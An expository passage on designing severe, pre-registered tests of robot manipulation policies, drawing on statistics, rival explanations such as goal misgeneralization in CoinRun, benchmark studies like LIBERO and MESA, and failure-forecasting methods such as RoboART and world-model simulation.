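The engineer has to fix the rule in advance because several cutoffs are defensible. An arm with a true success rate of 95% fails at least five of 40 trials 4.8% of the time, and at least seven about 0.3% of the time. If the cutoff were chosen after the trials, she could keep her claim despite six failures by choosing seven, and a competitor could reject it after five failures by choosing five. She also has to fix the number of trials in advance. If she can keep going until the tally looks better, the 1.4% figure no longer applies.

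Reproducibility becomes important once she tests many placements, because the chance that at least one fails the test by luck grows with each placement. Suppose she applies the rule at 30 placements, and the arm's true success rate is 95% at each. The chance that at least one placement produces six or more failures is about 34%. If she runs 40 new trials at any placement that does, and rejects the claim only if six or more fail again, the chance of a false rejection drops to about 0.6%.

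The rule also has to detect arms that fall short. The table shows how often one set of trials leads to rejection at different true success rates, for the rule above and for a rule with more trials.

| Rule | True rate 95% | True rate 90% | True rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject at 6 or more failures in 40 trials | 1.4% | 21% | 84% |
| Reject at 18 or more failures in 200 trials | 1.2% | 72% | over 99.9% |

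An arm with a true rate of 90% passes a 40-trial test about four times in five. The café owner should not take a pass as good evidence for 95%, because the test is not severe enough to distinguish the two rates. Requiring a second failed test before rejecting an arm makes it harder to reject bad arms as well as good ones. An arm with a true rate of 80% would fail two 40-trial tests in a row only about 70% of the time.

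More ambitious claims are easier to refute. If the engineer claimed a success rate of 99.9%, two failures in 40 trials would be enough to refute it, because an arm that good would produce them in only about one of every 1,300 sets of 40 trials. The café owner can therefore challenge very high advertised success rates even if she can run only a few dozen trials.

### Deciding what counts before the trials

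These calculations assume that everyone agrees on the number of failures. Suppose that after 40 trials, four cups have landed on the bare table and three more are lying on their sides on the tray. If the engineer's rule was only that the cup "ends up on the tray", it is vague enough for her to count four failures and keep her claim, and for the café owner to count seven and reject it.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing detailed success criteria ahead of time. In their example, a robot has to empty a cup of ice. "The robot poured the ice into the sink" is a poor criterion. A better one requires the robot to pick up the cup, pour out all the ice cubes, and put the cup back on the table without tipping it over. They suggest that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and somebody else score the trials, which makes ambiguous or incomplete wording easier to notice.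 They also want laboratories comparing several policies to alternate between them without telling the evaluator which one is running.

They also recommend a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about the steps of a task. In one of their experiments, two robot arms had to flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. One policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials. The rubric showed that it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23, but lifted the pancake afterwards in only 5. This result is strong evidence against the claim that the policy flips and serves pancakes, but it supports the claim that the policy flips them. If the developer had planned to test only the first claim, she should treat the second as new and test it on fresh trials.

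AI companies face a similar problem when they publish test results for language models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. A company typically claims that its model remains below some level of danger, so a high score would refute the claim. The standard therefore requires the report to state which test results, or other evidence, could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the company must also disclose whether it registered these conditions beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues want to stop companies from changing the conditions once they know the scores.

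In their sample text, an imaginary developer tells the British and American governments' AI testing institutes in advance that it will place its model in a higher risk category if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, another is that access to the model raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points, and a third is that testers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. Because these conditions contain numbers, an outsider who sees the results can mostly check whether the developer did what it said. Another condition, a "major" increase in threat level in at least four scenarios, leaves more room for argument unless the developer has also defined "major".

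McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess reporting, and they say that it does not measure the quality of the tests themselves. A developer could comply fully with this part of the standard by registering its thresholds months ahead, even if they were so high that no plausible model would reach them. The developer's claim would then be refutable in principle but unlikely to be refuted. To judge the severity of the test, a reader therefore has to ask how likely a dangerous model would have been to cross the thresholds. Publishing them at least gives the reader something definite to assess.

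### From a score to a wider claim

Even a carefully scored trial record does not by itself imply a claim about new conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt a framework from psychological testing to make the missing steps explicit. They write the inference as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a set of assumptions, and $I$ is the conclusion that someone wants to draw. They recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the assumptions it needs, gathering evidence for and against each, and then restricting the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

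For the cup arm, the measurement is 95 successes in 100 trials with the tray in its original spot. The engineer can conclude that the arm succeeds about 95% of the time on average over the same mix of conditions if she assumes that the trials were independent draws from that mix, that she had not used them to develop the policy, and that there were enough of them. To conclude that the arm succeeds wherever the tray stands, she must also assume that its performance stays much the same when the layout changes. If the arm failed with the tray moved, the measurement would still be correct, but this second conclusion would be false. At least one of the assumptions would then have to be false, most likely the one about layouts.

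Freiesleben and Zezulka apply their method to ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers treated falling error rates on ImageNet as a sign of general progress in image recognition. When another team rebuilt the test with new photographs, following the original procedure, the programs did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Studies using other sets of images also found large drops in scores and stable rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are poor evidence of how accurate a program will be on other image tasks, but fairly good evidence of which programs will do better than others. A claim about ranking might be enough for someone choosing between two robot arms, but the café owner needs a claim about the success rate because she has to pay for the broken cups.

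The engineer can follow Popper's advice to make bold claims and still restrict her conclusion to fit the evidence. She can state the wide claim before testing and, once the results are in, tell the café owner only as much of it as they support. If she starts with a claim restricted to trays within a centimetre of the original spot, it will probably survive every test, and the café owner will learn nothing about her own tables.

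The list of assumptions also helps her decide what to test. Freiesleben and Zezulka warn that a single false assumption may invalidate the inference from the score to the conclusion, and they advise researchers to concentrate on the weakest one. For the cup arm, that is the assumption about new layouts.

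## Choosing test conditions from rival explanations of success

The engineer can set up only a small fraction of the possible new layouts. Popper's advice to look for faults where they might be expected suggests a more selective method than choosing layouts at random or picking those that look hardest. She asks what else could explain the arm's 95 successes. For each rival explanation, she looks for a condition in which the arm should fail if that explanation is right but succeed if her claim is right, and runs her trials there.

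### Three rivals for the cup arm

Suppose the arm also receives a written instruction. In every demonstration, the instruction was "put the cup on the tray", the tray was red and stood in the same spot, and the table was otherwise clear. The engineer now makes a broader claim than she made to the café. She says the arm puts the cup on whichever object the instruction names, whatever that object's colour and wherever it is within reach, even with one other object on the table.

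The demonstrations fit at least three narrower rules equally well. The arm may carry every cup to the tray's old position, which it has memorised. It may follow colour and carry the cup to whatever is red. Or it may recognise the tray by its shape and take the cup there regardless of the instruction. The table shows where the cup should end up under each explanation.

| Test condition | Claim is true | Memorised position | Follows colour | Ignores the instruction |
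|---|---|---|---|---|
| The red tray stands 20 cm from its old spot | Tray | **Bare table** | Tray | Tray |
| A blue tray stands in the old spot, and a red napkin lies elsewhere | Tray | Tray | **Napkin** | Tray |
| A red plate stands in the old spot and a blue tray elsewhere. The instruction is "put the cup on the plate" | Plate | Plate | Plate | **Tray** |
| The cup is wet, and everything else is as in training | Tray, with more drops | Tray, with more drops | Tray, with more drops | Tray, with more drops |

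The test with the plate needs the most care. If the engineer had added a plate to the old layout and asked for it, all three narrower rules would have sent the cup to the tray, and she couldn't have told which one was responsible. She instead makes the plate red and puts it in the old spot, so the position and colour rules would both send the cup to the plate, and a cup on the tray points to the ignored instruction.

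The wet cup is hard to hold, but testing with it doesn't show whether the arm looks for the tray, because the grip fails for reasons unrelated to where the arm is heading. The café owner may still want this test to check the gripper if her cups come straight from the dishwasher.

By contrast, a single trial with the tray moved is strong evidence whether it succeeds or fails. Suppose the engineer expects a 95% success rate if her claim is true, and 1% if the arm memorised the position, since a cup might land on the tray by accident. One success then favours her claim by 95 to 1, and one failure favours memorisation by about 20 to 1.

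She should also record where each cup went. A policy that had memorised the position would set the cup down neatly on the old spot. Dropping the cup halfway to the new spot is also a failure, but it suggests trouble with the grip or the longer reach.

### CoinRun

The model case for this reasoning is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates new levels, so a policy can't succeed by memorising a series of moves. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained policies on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places that the character could reach, the character generally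 ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

The character still dodged the obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the policy keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the character dies or gets stuck. A lower score could result from either kind of failure, but running skilfully past the coin fits "go right" much better.

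The score can also hide the problem. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained policy collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. A character running right picks up many coins in passing, so the score would be well above zero even if the rival explanation were true. The trained policy may have scored slightly higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, and it did run on past the coin. Before counting a success as evidence against a rival explanation, a tester has to work out how often the policy would succeed by accident if that explanation were true.

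Since the coin always stood beside a wall, the policy could have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. To distinguish these explanations, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. A policy that had learned to head for the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but theirs went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

In another of their experiments, a mouse learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When then offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what was claimed about yellow lines.

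Langosco and colleagues also tested their explanation by changing the training. If the policy learned "go right" because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, it should do better when the coin is sometimes elsewhere during training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), policies trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level found coins placed anywhere in it.

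### Do robot policies look and listen?

Robot policies could similarly succeed on the LIBERO benchmark by following a narrower rule, which is to move to a memorised position. According to *LIBERO-PRO*, the benchmark's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted too slightly to see. When the study moved the target objects further, two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, failed completely once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units in the simulator, and the newer π0.5 lasted until about 0.4. The arms kept heading for the old positions. Even when the target was removed altogether, the arm closed its gripper where the object had been. A policy that had memorised the object's position would move this way, though whether an impossible task can count against a policy is a separate question.

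*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. One of the best, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97.1% of the original tasks. Its success rate was 92.4% with new backgrounds, 59.7% with the camera moved and 37.2% with the arm starting in a different pose. The paper also tested two kinds of layout change separately. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely affected five of the models, while moving the target greatly reduced their success. A model could ignore the extra objects either because it attends to the right one or because it replays a memorised motion, and only the test with the moved target distinguishes these explanations.

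Rewording the instructions had surprisingly little effect on OpenVLA-OFT. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the model understood the new wording, it picked out keywords, or it paid little attention to the instruction. They thought the keyword explanation unlikely because some rewordings had replaced the keywords. To decide between the other two, they tested the model with no instruction, and then with an instruction that named a different object, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup.

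| Change to the instruction | If the model follows instructions | If it ignores them | Result for OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same task | Success | Success | Fell from 97.1% to 81.5% |
| No instruction | Failure, unless the scene gives the task away | Success | Little change on one set of tasks, a large fall on the longest tasks |
| A different object in the same scene | Takes the new object | Takes the old object | Success near zero, and the model tended to go for the old object |

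Success under a blank instruction is only weak evidence that a model ignores language, because a model that understands language might still do the sensible thing if the scene suggests only one task. Naming a different object is a better test, since a model that follows the instruction should send the arm to a different place than a model that ignores it. Near-zero success could also mean that the model lacked the skill to pick up the tomato sauce, but that would not explain why it went for the soup.

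These figures describe models from 2025, and scores have since risen. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* averaged 87.8% on the LIBERO-Plus changes, with π0.5 only 2.1 points behind, although camera shifts and large rearrangements remained difficult. Its 91.2% on reworded instructions is ambiguous for the same reason as OpenVLA-OFT's 81.5%. Rewording the instruction doesn't change the target, so a policy that ignored the instruction could score just as well.

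MESA, a simulated benchmark, removes this ambiguity by making the instruction necessary. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for Compositional, Semantic, and Spatial Generalization in Robotics*, trained seven kinds of policy on the same 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks. They then tested familiar tasks and four separate kinds of change: new positions, new examples of familiar objects, new kinds of object, and new combinations of familiar steps. Each scene offers several tasks that the policy could carry out. In an earlier draft, *MESA*, Wilcox and colleagues define a policy's language-following rate as

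$$L = \frac{S}{S + D},$$

where $S$ is how often it completes the requested task and $D$ is how often it fails at that task but completes another one. In a scene with an orange, an apple, a bowl and a basket, their method counts five possible placements, so a policy that chose among them at random would score 20%. On familiar tasks, π0.5 scored 87.6%, which is strong evidence that it uses the instruction. A policy trained without a large pretrained model scored 18.9%. With unfamiliar kinds of object, π0.5 fell to 44.1%, so when it completed some task, it was usually the wrong one.

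MESA also shows why a tester needs matched comparisons. On the same tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 73.0% with objects in familiar positions to 68.6% with objects in new positions. These tasks were easier than the full set of familiar tasks, so comparing the 68.6% with π0.5's 62.8% success rate on the full set would wrongly suggest that moving the objects helped. In the matched comparison, the success rate of another model, GR00T N1.6, fell from 46.0% to 23.2%. Memorised positions are therefore a much more serious rival explanation of success for GR00T N1.6 than for π0.5.

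To test whether a policy has memorised a separate motion for each arm, a two-armed version of the benchmark gives a task to the arm that did not perform it in training. Most policies performed slightly worse on simple tasks and much worse when they had to operate something with moving parts.

In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) tested policies trained only on real robots in 120 simulated tasks, with ten trials per task. π0.5 had the highest success rate, 28.0%, but this fell to 15.3% when the instructions were vaguer. Yang and colleagues treat the drop as a weakness, since a policy that had understood the goal should cope with either wording. The drop is also evidence against the idea that π0.5 ignores instructions, because a policy that did so would have scored about the same with both wordings.

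In two simple tasks with varied surroundings, π0.5 succeeded in at least 90% of trials under every change of lighting, but in only 60% when the wrist camera was moved. It succeeded in 95% of trials when objects were placed at random within 20 centimetres of their usual positions, and in 62.5% when the range was 30 centimetres. A tester who varied only the lighting would have overestimated how well the policy handles changes in its surroundings.

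How severely a 20-centimetre shift tests a policy depends on the policy's training data. The tray never moved in the cup arm's training data, whereas the data for a policy trained on many tables may include objects all over them. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, therefore propose comparing each test task directly with the policy's training data to establish what kind of generalization the task tests.

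If the training data do vary, another plausible rival explanation is that the policy works only between the cases it has seen. Macaluso, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inductive Generalization for Robotic Manipulation* that tests with new lighting, clutter or objects mostly don't rule this out. Their protocol makes a task progressively harder beyond the training range, much as researchers test language models on longer and longer sequences. Policies that coped with distracting objects failed these harder tests.

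Suppose the engineer retrains the cup arm with the tray placed anywhere within 20 centimetres of its old spot. An arm that blends remembered motions should succeed throughout that area and get worse outside it, so she could test it at 25, 30 and 35 centimetres. She has to keep the tray comfortably within reach, because beyond that the arm would fail whatever it had learned, as with the wet cup.

### A formal test of one rival

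Statisticians can turn a rival explanation into a hypothesis and state how strong the evidence must be to reject it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) does this for programs that predict yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a law school uses such a program to predict which applicants will do well. The rival explanation is that the program mainly predicts something it should not, such as an applicant's race or gender.

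Coston measures the error, or loss, when the program's score serves to predict a permitted outcome $Y$, such as good first-year grades. She compares it with the loss when the same score serves to predict the forbidden quantity $\tilde{Y}$. With one permitted outcome, the hypothesis under test is

$$H_0: \ \mathbb{E}[L_{\tilde{Y}}] \le \mathbb{E}[L_Y],$$

which means that the program predicts the forbidden quantity at least as well as the permitted one. If the data reject this hypothesis, the verdict is "discriminant", and the program has passed. Otherwise the verdict is "indiscriminant", which sounds like a conviction but is inconclusive. The program may track the forbidden quantity, or there may be too few data to show that it does not. The test limits the risk of wrongly clearing a program and makes no such promise about failing a good one.

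Coston trained an admissions model on applicants' test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year law school grades would be above the median. The test used three permitted outcomes (first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam) and one forbidden quantity, either gender or race. For each person, Coston ranked these four by how well the model's score predicted them, after rescaling the score separately for each outcome. The model passed the test for gender, which ranked last for 45.7% of people and first for only 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which ranked first for 91%. A version trained specifically to conceal race did not pass either.

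The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. About 93% of the people in the data were white, so a score with no information about race or grades, rescaled to predict race, would give everyone a 93% chance of being white. Its loss would be about 0.07 for each white person, compared with 0.69 for an outcome that splits people evenly, such as above-median grades. Race would therefore look easier to predict than those grades for 93% of people. Coston rescales the scores partly to keep such differences from distorting the comparison, but this one remains after rescaling.

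Another of Coston's results is better evidence for the concern about race, because it does not depend on how common each group is. If we pick one white and one non-white applicant at random, the model gives the white applicant the higher score about 89% of the time. If we pick one applicant with above-median first-year grades and one without, it scores the better student higher only about 63% of the time.

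The test applies to predictors, and a robot's policy produces movements instead of probabilities. The engineer can still use the test's logic by treating the rival explanation as the hypothesis to reject. With the tray moved, she could record whether each cup lands nearer to the tray or to its old spot. Her hypothesis would be that cups land nearer to the old spot at least half the time. If all ten cups land nearer to the tray, the probability of that result under the hypothesis is at most 1 in 1,024, and she can reject it. If only six do, the probability of six or more can be as high as 38%, and the result is inconclusive. Like Coston's test, this one can rule out only one explanation, so an arm could pass it and still miss the tray by a few centimetres every time.

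### When the list of rivals falls short

The engineer can test only the rivals she has thought of. Langosco and colleagues ruled out "go to the wall", but they acknowledge that other goals might explain what their policies did. Published lists help her find more rivals. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) set out the forms of generalization they consider important for robots, because each research group had been testing its own selection. Forecasts of where a policy will fail can also suggest rivals, and randomly chosen conditions offer some protection against rivals that nobody has listed.

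Testers are also likely to overlook whatever the designers overlooked. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that every benchmark contains a theory of the ability it measures, often the same theory that guided the design of the systems under test. Developers then improve their systems against the benchmark, and a good score gradually comes to define the ability. For example, CoinRun is one of a family of games built to test generalization, and its levels vary endlessly, but by default the coin stays at the right-hand end. Training and testing on these levels rely on the same assumption, that the coin's position doesn't matter.

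Kalaitzidis proposes to start from the claimed ability, work out what mechanism it requires, and ask whether a system without that mechanism could pass the test. His example is a proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn on their own, which would compare how many attempts a machine and a person need to learn a new task. Kalaitzidis objects that a machine could do well because its earlier training had prepared it, without learning from the results of its attempts. He would disrupt the feedback from those attempts during the test and see whether the learning changes.

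He considers a benchmark invalid if any system without the right mechanism can pass it, which is stricter than the café owner needs. If the arm finds the tray by its shadow and never misses under any lighting her claim covers, she has no reason to reject it. Another mechanism matters to her only if it would make the arm fail under conditions her claim covers.

Several rival explanations can also be true at once. Suppose the arm goes to the old spot if it sees any object there, and otherwise goes to whatever is red. It finds the red tray after a 20-centimetre move because the old spot is empty. It finds the blue tray in the old spot despite the napkin, and it puts the cup on the red plate when told to. This arm passes all three separating tests, but it will fail when a blue tray stands somewhere new.

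The engineer can catch the mixed rule with a combined test. She puts a red tray in the old spot and a blue plate elsewhere, then gives the instruction "put the cup on the plate". The arm would put the cup on the tray if it were relying on memorised position, following colour, ignoring the instruction or using the mixed rule, so success is evidence against all four explanations. If the arm fails, she needs the separate tests to find out why.

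Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse under pairs of changes than its results under single changes would predict if the effects were independent. They ran the model 2,000 times under each of several changes and each pair of them. If one change left 60% of the original successes and another left 80%, for example, independent effects would leave 48% under both. A policy's scores under single changes can therefore overstate how well it will perform when several things change together, as they usually do outside a laboratory.

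It is hard to change only one condition at a time. When the engineer moves the tray, she also changes how far the arm must reach, the angles of its joints and perhaps whether the arm blocks the camera's view. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a system for simulating factory tasks, moving one fixture can mean moving the parts, their supports and the space the robot needs for access. The paper recommends matched versions of a scene that hold the other conditions fixed. *ManipScope* (2026) sorts its 48 test scenes into three levels by what they require of the robot, but cautions that these are not measured levels of difficulty, because an object's shape and the movements needed can also affect the result.

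If the cup arm misses the moved tray, the engineer should check whether the new spot is harder to reach. She can train a second arm of the same kind with the tray always in the new spot. If that arm succeeds, reach does not explain why the original arm missed.

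## Forecasting where a policy will break

An engineer can use rival explanations to decide what to vary, but she also has to guess which changes will hurt her particular arm, and people often guess wrong. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations. In real trials, changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the arm's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing unusually close made almost no difference. An engineer might reasonably have expected the height change to matter less than the person, because the objects in the demonstrations had lain in many places on the table.

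Majumdar and colleagues didn't ask anyone to forecast these results, but other researchers have measured people's expectations of language models. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people judge where else a model will succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions that people chose to give them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that current AI systems lack some of the abilities that underlie human performance, so intuitions about which skills go together can badly mislead us.

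Asking the system itself is not much better. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had language models rate the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. The models rated the hardest tasks as hard, but their ratings of the other tasks barely tracked their own success. A robot policy that outputs only movements can't give such ratings at all, so the engineer has to forecast its failures another way.

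### Forecasting from unfamiliar images

Majumdar and colleagues built RoboART, a method that forecasts failures without moving the robot. It starts with photographs that the robot's cameras took at the beginning of ordinary trials. The engineer chooses a change, such as a person near the table, and an image editor adds it to each photograph by following a written instruction. The editor makes four versions of each photograph, and a vision-language model, a program that can answer questions about pictures, picks the one that best matches the instruction or rejects them all.

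RoboART then feeds each edited image to the policy and reads out $\phi(o)$, the list of numbers with which the policy internally represents image $o$. It measures how far this list lies from the list for an ordinary image $o'$:

$$d(o, o') = 1 - \frac{\phi(o) \cdot \phi(o')}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o')\|}.$$

An image's anomaly score is its average distance to the few ordinary images nearest to it. Since the distance depends on the policy's representation, two images that look alike to a person may be far apart.

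The method also needs a cutoff above which an image counts as anomalous, and it takes this from the arm's ordinary success rate. If the arm normally succeeds 65% of the time, RoboART sets the cutoff so that about 35% of ordinary images held back from training lie above it. The forecast for a changed condition is then

$$\text{predicted success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{edited images above the cutoff}}{\text{all edited images}}.$$

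For example, if 90 of 100 images with a different table height have anomaly scores above the cutoff, RoboART forecasts a success rate of 10%. Failures may not increase in step with anomalies, so Majumdar and colleagues had to test the forecasts on a real robot.

The researchers tested two policies with different designs, each of which succeeded about 65% of the time under ordinary conditions. The twelve changes were three colours of lighting, three colours of table background, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. The researchers ran each policy at least 20 times under each change, more than 500 trials in all. On average, the forecasts differed from the measured success rate by 0.10 for the first policy and 0.19 for the second. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the forecasts rank all twelve changes correctly, was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7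 for the second.

Some of the error comes from running only 20 trials, since even a perfect forecast would then miss the measured rate by up to about 0.09 on average. An error of 0.10 is close to that level, but 0.19 is about twice as large, although the paper calls it roughly within the range of noise. The ranking of the changes matters more than the exact rates when choosing what to test first, and RoboART correctly identified table height as a serious problem and the person as a minor one.

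Majumdar and colleagues also used the forecasts to guide retraining. They collected about an hour of new demonstrations under each of the three changes where the first policy was predicted to do worst (blue lighting, a blue background and the different table height). After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often as before under those changes, and two to five times as often under other colours of lighting and background. They did not compare it with a policy that had received as much new data from randomly chosen conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the forecasts.

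RoboART can only forecast the effect of changes that show up in a picture. A heavier cup that looks the same as the original will get the same forecast. The image edits are also imperfect, since recolouring the light leaves the shadows unchanged. RoboART uses only the first moment of each trial.

RoboART's reliance on the policy's own representation could be a more serious weakness for the cup arm. If the arm replays one motion, its policy may never have learned to represent the tray's position. An image with the tray moved might then have a low anomaly score, and RoboART would forecast success where the arm is bound to miss. The engineer should therefore test the moved tray whatever the forecast.

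The opposite error is to predict failure when a scene is unfamiliar but the robot succeeds. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reduces such false alarms by predicting failure, while the robot is moving, only if the observations are unusual and the policy's choice of actions is highly uncertain. Requiring both signs gave far fewer false alarms than requiring only one, and the method still caught 91% of failures.

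### Choosing the most informative trial

RoboART makes all its forecasts before any trial under the changed conditions. An engineer can also use each trial's result to improve the forecast for the next. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) do this with a surrogate, a model that predicts a trial's outcome without running the robot. They fit the surrogate to the results so far, use it to choose the next trial, and refit it when the result comes in.

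The surrogate predicts how well a robot arm will perform for any combination of object position, table height and camera position. It also has to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. One way is to train several neural networks on the same results from different random starting points and compare their predictions. These tend to agree where the results strongly constrain them, and may differ elsewhere.

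The next trial should be the one whose outcome would teach the surrogate most. Liao and colleagues tried several rules for finding it. One of them, Bayesian active learning by disagreement, scores a condition $c$ by

$$I(c) = H\big[\text{combined prediction for } c\big] - \text{average of } H\big[\text{each network's prediction for } c\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The score is high when each network is confident but they contradict one another. Suppose that the engineer has two such networks for the cup arm and is considering three tray positions:

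| Tray position | Success rate predicted by network A | Success rate predicted by network B | Combined chance of failure | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left corner | 5% | 5% | 95% | 0 bits |
| Far edge | 5% | 95% | 50% | 0.71 bits |
| Near edge | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

If she wants an accurate map of where the arm works, she should test the far edge, because the result will show which network is wrong. A failure is just as likely at the near edge, but both networks already predict about a 50% chance of failure there. If she wants to refute the claim that the arm succeeds at every placement, she should test the left corner and run the full set of trials that her rejection rule requires. Programs that search for failures also aim to refute such claims, for instance by steering towards trials with a low robustness value, which measures how far a trial was from breaking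 a formal requirement. A program that selects trials only by how likely they are to fail may keep testing a corner it has already covered. Selecting trials by how much information they would provide avoids this repetition.

To measure the benefit, Liao and colleagues first tested a vision-language-action model, π0, under every feasible combination of their three factors. Across three tasks, this took 2,331 real trials of about a minute each. They then replayed the results as if a tester could run only 100 trials per task, with the first 30 chosen at random. Active selection typically matched the best accuracy of random selection with 20 to 40 fewer trials. Random selection still performed well, and the saving applies to the accuracy of the whole map, not to the number of failures found. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) had earlier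 used a similar method to decide which policy to run on which task, and also accounted for the cost of each trial.

Table height mattered least of the three factors in these trials but was among the most damaging changes for Majumdar and colleagues' arm, so an engineer who judged its importance from one robot would have been wrong about the other. Differences in training probably explain much of this contrast. Liao and colleagues gave demonstrations with the table 1 inch and 3 inches above a reference level, then tested it at 2 inches, between the two familiar heights.

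Liao and colleagues also found that the conditions with the worst scores were not the best places to collect extra demonstrations. Under some conditions, the arm did worse after the additional training. An engineer therefore can't work out how to fix a weak spot just from a forecast that correctly identifies it.

### Predicting whole trials with a world model

A surrogate that predicts a score directly from the conditions leaves out everything that happens during the trial. A world model is a learned program that predicts what happens next from the current situation and an action. When an engineer connects it to a policy, the policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next camera image, and the policy responds to that image. Repeating this produces a predicted trial, which researchers often call an imagined trial.

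*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a video generator, Veo, to predict how well robot policies will perform, and compares the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. For the strongest version, Veo correctly predicted that unfamiliar distracting objects would reduce the success rate least, a new background more, and a new object to handle most. Predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86, although the predicted rates were all too low.

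A predicted video can also show how a policy fails. In one video, the policy was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but went for a more familiar banana, which suggests that the failure came from ignoring the instruction rather than from a weak grip. In another, a robot told to grab a red block touched a person's hand. Recreating such scenes with props produced the same unsafe behaviour. But the videos lasted only eight seconds, and in some, objects appeared out of nowhere.

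Agreement can be closer when the aim is to compare policies. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted success rates for six robot policies correlated at 0.983 with the real ones over 90 matched sessions per policy. The world model received each policy's actions along with the first image, so it had to predict the effects of the actions but not the actions themselves. An average over 90 sessions also does not show which conditions break a policy, which the engineer needs to know.

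Predictions tend to be weakest in altered scenes, where an evaluator needs them most. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot policy that predicts the video of its own actions, and examines 20 of its failures in familiar scenes and 20 in altered ones. In familiar scenes, the prediction matched what happened, including the failure, in 19 of the 20. In altered scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from how the policy perceived the scene. In these, either the prediction differed from what happened, or the policy grasped the wrong object and predicted that it would. *Physical AI* adds that a world model can show an unfamiliar action succeeding when the action is physically impossible, and that the program judging the videos also makes mistakes.

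The same actions can also lead to different outcomes. If a robot drops an open bag from high above a table, the contents may or may not spill, and a single predicted video may show only the lucky case. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for the unlucky one. Their video models turn an array of random numbers, the noise, into a video. With the first image and the actions fixed, the noise alone determines which future appears. StressDream adjusts it step by step to increase

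$$\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}),$$

where the probabilities are a vision-language model's answers to whether the video shows a described event, such as coffee beans spilling. A second term keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, since otherwise the video may show something that could not happen.

With this steering, the world model predicted 94% of recorded robot failures, up from 54%. Seo and colleagues measured false alarms separately, on a simulated car whose steering reversed at random a fifth of the time. In that test, StressDream found most of the possible crashes and rarely predicted one that could not occur, but without the second term it gave many false alarms. Seo and colleagues also retrained a robot policy, giving less weight to demonstrations that failed under this steering, and its success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

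StressDream can find only futures that the world model can generate. A driving model that had never trained on collisions could not generate them even when steered. If the cup arm's world model had learned only from videos where the cup stayed upright, a forecast of no spills would be no evidence that the arm won't spill. Each video also takes several minutes to generate, which limits how many conditions the engineer can screen.

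### Counting only new failures of the final policy

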